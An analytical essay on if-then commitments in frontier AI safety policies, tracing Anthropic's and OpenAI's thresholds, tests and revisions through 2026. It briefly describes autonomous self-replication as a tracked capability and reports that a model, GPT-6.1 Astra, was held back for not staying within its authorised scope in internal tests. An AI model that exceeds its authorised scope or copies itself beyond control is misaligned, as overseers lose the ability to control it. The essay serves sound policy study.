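Following a decision rule about a model's release can cost an AI developer months of revenue. In an *if-then commitment*, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. In an example from a 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that consumers cannot easily get this help from it.

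People who disagree about the risk can still agree on such a rule. Someone who thinks the capability is imminent expects the rule to require safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects the rule to require little more than the tests. By December 2025, twelve developers had published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine with capability thresholds, nine with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development.

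### From a dangerous capability to a required response

An if-then commitment has five parts, and a fault in any of them can defeat it:

| Part | In the weapons example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Advising a novice well enough to give a substantial chance of success | The developer worries about the wrong capability |
| Test that stands for it | Biology questions, or harmless laboratory tasks | A model that answers questions well may be little help in a laboratory |
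| Score | The result that counts as a warning | Weak prompting hides what the model can do, or memorised answers inflate the score |
| Safety buffer | Acting while the model still seems some way short | Nobody knows how far short it is |
| Required response | Filters that users cannot get around, and secure storage of the model | The safeguards are not ready, or the policy lets the developer go ahead anyway |

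Nobody can run the ideal test, which would give novices the model and see whether they managed to build and release a weapon. Most developers instead use tests that are much easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy biology test probably cannot replace an expert adviser, so a low score is good evidence of safety, but a high score is much weaker evidence of danger. Once models pass nearly all of these tests, the tests are *saturated*, and the developer can neither rule out the danger nor confirm it.

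The score also depends on how thoroughly the developer tests the model. Suppose a policy counts a task as passed if the model succeeds in at least 10% of attempts. A model exactly at that level will fail ten attempts in a row 35% of the time, and the developer needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. In a 2024 review that appears in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

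Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer in *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods. The company admitted in the same review that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. A buffer also lasts less time when progress speeds up. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a 2024 discussion of the policy, mentions growth in effective compute of 35 times a year. At that rate a sixfold buffer lasts about six months, or about three if progress doubles in speed.

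### Sharp and judged thresholds

A threshold can be *sharp*, such as a score on a named test, or *judged*, meaning somebody has to decide whether a description fits. An outsider with access to the model can show that it has crossed a sharp threshold, but can only disagree with the developer about whether it has crossed a judged one.

However, a precise threshold can still be hard to enforce and can miss real gains in capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's leaders for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They would base the limits on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from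 step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published perplexity values also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold, assessed by judgment, for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one year, which takes more than doubling each researcher's productivity.

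This describes the feared event much better than a coding test would. But the words "expects" and "plausibly" leave much to the judgment of the company that wants to release the model. A developer could combine the two kinds of threshold by using a precise score cutoff to trigger a review that relies on judgment. The review would have a deadline, and the safeguards would apply if it was inconclusive. A bad test would then usually lead to an unnecessary review instead of deciding a release.

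### The dispute over autonomous replication

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3 once a model showed early signs of autonomous self-replication, the ability to copy itself to other computers and keep itself running. The policy defined these early signs as a 50% success rate on the tasks in an appendix. The five tasks listed there were placeholders, and the policy stated that they would almost certainly change.

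In its 2024 report on tests of Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic called a similar level a "yellow line", or warning sign. A commenter on *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* could not tell how the new red and yellow lines related to ASL-3. Another critic argued that Anthropic had turned a binding threshold into a warning without formally amending its policy. The critic agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold, but objected to how Anthropic would have responded if it had.

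The critic withdrew the claim on 15 October 2024, the day version 2.0 of the policy took effect, writing that the old policy had been ambiguous but had not really made the commitment in question. Another reader, commenting under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, checked the original text and also found Anthropic's account basically right, though confusing. Anthropic admitted that it had replaced the placeholder tasks even though the policy could be read as requiring a formal update first.

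Version 2.0 turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but does not automatically require those safeguards. Anthropic said it no longer thought capabilities at this level called for ASL-3. That may well be right, and no release seems to have depended on the change. But more than a year after Anthropic published the threshold, careful readers still disagreed about what it meant. Anthropic could have prevented most of this disagreement by stating whether the threshold referred to those five tasks or to any tasks of similar difficulty.

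### The end of the pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment on 24 February 2026. It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, to which Anthropic "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit".

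Anthropic's reason is that one developer's pause may not make the world safer. If others carry on with weaker protections, the least careful company sets the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Under version 3.4, in effect since July, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The delay can then last as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.
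- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained the risk, and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Neither promise would require a delay in a close race with careless competitors, when the pressure to release early is greatest. Anthropic has not promised to pause in other circumstances, though it would "strongly consider" doing so.

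In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI says it thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow in practice. But it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but warned that this was becoming harder to rule out and required more subjective assessments than it liked. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of the relevant tests were saturated, and the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic was therefore already struggling to show that its models were below a threshold when it loosened its pause commitment. The timing doesn't show that this difficulty caused the change,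 but preregistration is meant to remove doubt about whether results influenced a rule.

### A threshold met in November 2026

Anthropic revised the research threshold twice more that year. In April it clarified that "double" meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even when progress would have been much slower without AI tools. Anthropic wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

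In November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's main estimate, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

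Whether 1.9 counts as double depends on a rule for handling uncertainty, which the policy does not contain:

| Possible rule | Verdict on 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
|---|---|
| Crossed only if the whole interval is above 2 | Not crossed |
| Crossed if the best estimate is at least 2 | Not crossed |
| Crossed unless the data rule out 2 | Crossed |

For an early warning of a serious danger, the third rule makes the most sense. The multiple also depends on the baseline, which under the policy is a period when AI contributed little to research. If AI tools were already speeding up the work before October 2025, the true multiple is higher than 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

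Anthropic reached the same conclusion within days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November, made as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, in which the company states that it has met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had stated that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction.

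Anthropic declared a threshold met just before a share sale, which counts in its favour. But the declaration does not by itself require the company to delay anything, since the two promises above also depend on competitors. The policy does require an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model above the threshold. Anthropic also promises to work on security and to monitor its own AI development more closely.

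A developer may also be late to notice that it has crossed a threshold that depends on judgement. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic admitted it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to do so again. The company was considering another update to its policy to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

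### Two decisions about Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Under the general definition that METR quotes, a capability is Critical if it could plausibly open up an unprecedented kind of route to severe harm, so this threshold also depends on judgment.

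On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. After more tests, the company concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that a suitably equipped Astra can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without step-by-step human direction. AFP reported that OpenAI began to release the model two days later. The company had strengthened the safeguards and restricted access to the model's full cyber capabilities.

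This is the clearest case here of a threshold working as intended. OpenAI had defined the level beforehand, acted while the evidence was still uncertain, and applied its most serious label to its own product. But OpenAI also decided for itself whether the safeguards were sufficient. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework by 18 August, while still assessing the first model to come near the Critical level. Rewriting the rules at that point may improve them, but outsiders cannot rule out that OpenAI fitted them to Astra.

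The required response had also become less definite. An earlier version of the framework, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, let OpenAI continue developing a model only if it scored "high" or below after safeguards. The later version lets development continue if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, instead of requiring them to reduce it to a stated level.

The second decision concerned a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, names the model as an example of those the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

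No published threshold seems to have required OpenAI to shelve the model. METR's comparison lists the areas that OpenAI's framework tracked in 2025 as biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model might exceed its instructions in any of these areas or outside them. So OpenAI released a model that had crossed its highest published threshold and withheld another for a fault that its published thresholds did not cover. Both decisions may have been right, since safeguards can limit access to a hacking skill but help less against a model that ignores its limits. Still, the shelving is evidence that OpenAI was willing to delay a product, but not that a rule required the delay.

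OpenAI has since introduced *safety cases*, structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. To turn the 6.1 decision into a rule that outsiders could check, OpenAI would also have to state, before testing the next model, which test it will use and how often a model may exceed its scope in that test.

### When the best test is slower than the release

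The most informative tests may take longer than developers are prepared to wait. The biology trial described earlier ran for eight weeks, after more than a year of work by a team of four. A member of the team, writing for METR, reports that four new frontier models came out during the trial. Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and their planned release date.

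The METR post therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, each testing several models together. The results would show how far developers can trust the quick benchmarks they run before each release. For example, if models with a certain benchmark score give novices no real help, a developer could use that score as evidence for the next few releases.

This plan works only if the developer can still change course after the release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards when a trial has bad results, but it cannot do so for copies that people have downloaded. The plan also assumes that a few months of higher risk would be tolerable.

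Safeguards also take time to build, so the METR post distinguishes when a developer should start work on them from when they must be reliable. Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build and a trial takes three months to run. If the developer waits for the trial's results before building, the trial has to begin at least nine months before the model becomes dangerous. A developer that starts building when a cheap benchmark gives its first warning can work while the trial runs, and needs only six months' lead time. In either case, the developer should decide how it will respond to each result before the results arrive, because it will have very little time afterwards.

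### Who may change the threshold, and when

Critics of flexible policies argue that a commitment barely constrains a company that can rewrite it. When Anthropic dropped its pre-specified tests in 2024, some readers objected that the first policy had at least tied the company's response to measurable results, while the new one depended on the company's own assessment. The history of the pause pledge partly supports these critics, since Anthropic dropped the pledge once it decided it could no longer keep it alone.

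Defenders reply that a rigid policy can be worse than a flexible one. Anthropic argued in 2024 that predefined tests may miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each in advance. The replication threshold supports this argument, because Anthropic came to think it had been set too low. So do the saturated tests of 2026, because a policy that tied a pause to them might have forced Anthropic to stop work over scores that no longer distinguished a useful assistant from an automated researcher.

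A middle course is to allow revisions but require the developer to publish each one, with its reasons, before the next result is known. Anthropic already publishes each new version by the date it takes effect and logs the changes, usually with reasons. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) also keeps the original wording of former safety goals, with their dates and outcomes. But Anthropic has no rule that a revision must be published before the next result is known. It narrowed its research threshold on 8 July, a week before METR assessed its models, when it presumably already had some data on how fast its research was going. Anthropic still declared the narrower threshold met in November, but a reader in July could not have known that it would.

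"Before the next result" is hard to define in a company that tests its models constantly. A workable version might treat changes differently according to their direction:

1. A stricter threshold or response applies at once.
2. A looser one applies only to models whose training starts after the developer has published the change.
3. Until then, the developer reports its verdict under both the old and the new wording.
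4. If a test is saturated or faulty, the developer treats the threshold as crossed until it has a replacement or an outside reviewer agrees that the model is below it.

The second rule uses the same idea as registering a study for a model that does not exist yet. The fourth rule gives the developer a reason to replace its tests before they saturate. But it could also require expensive safeguards for a harmless model, so the policy needs a deadline for the outside review.

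Nobody can enforce such rules if they are purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 makes them partly enforceable by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they define and assess their thresholds, and to comply with it. But the developer still writes the framework, and may promise less once a promise is enforceable. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi quotes the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic was the first company to supplement its main policy with a separate, weaker compliance framework, which has no binding provisions on internal use of its models. The European Union's code of practice limits this freedom slightly by requiring developers who sign it to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.
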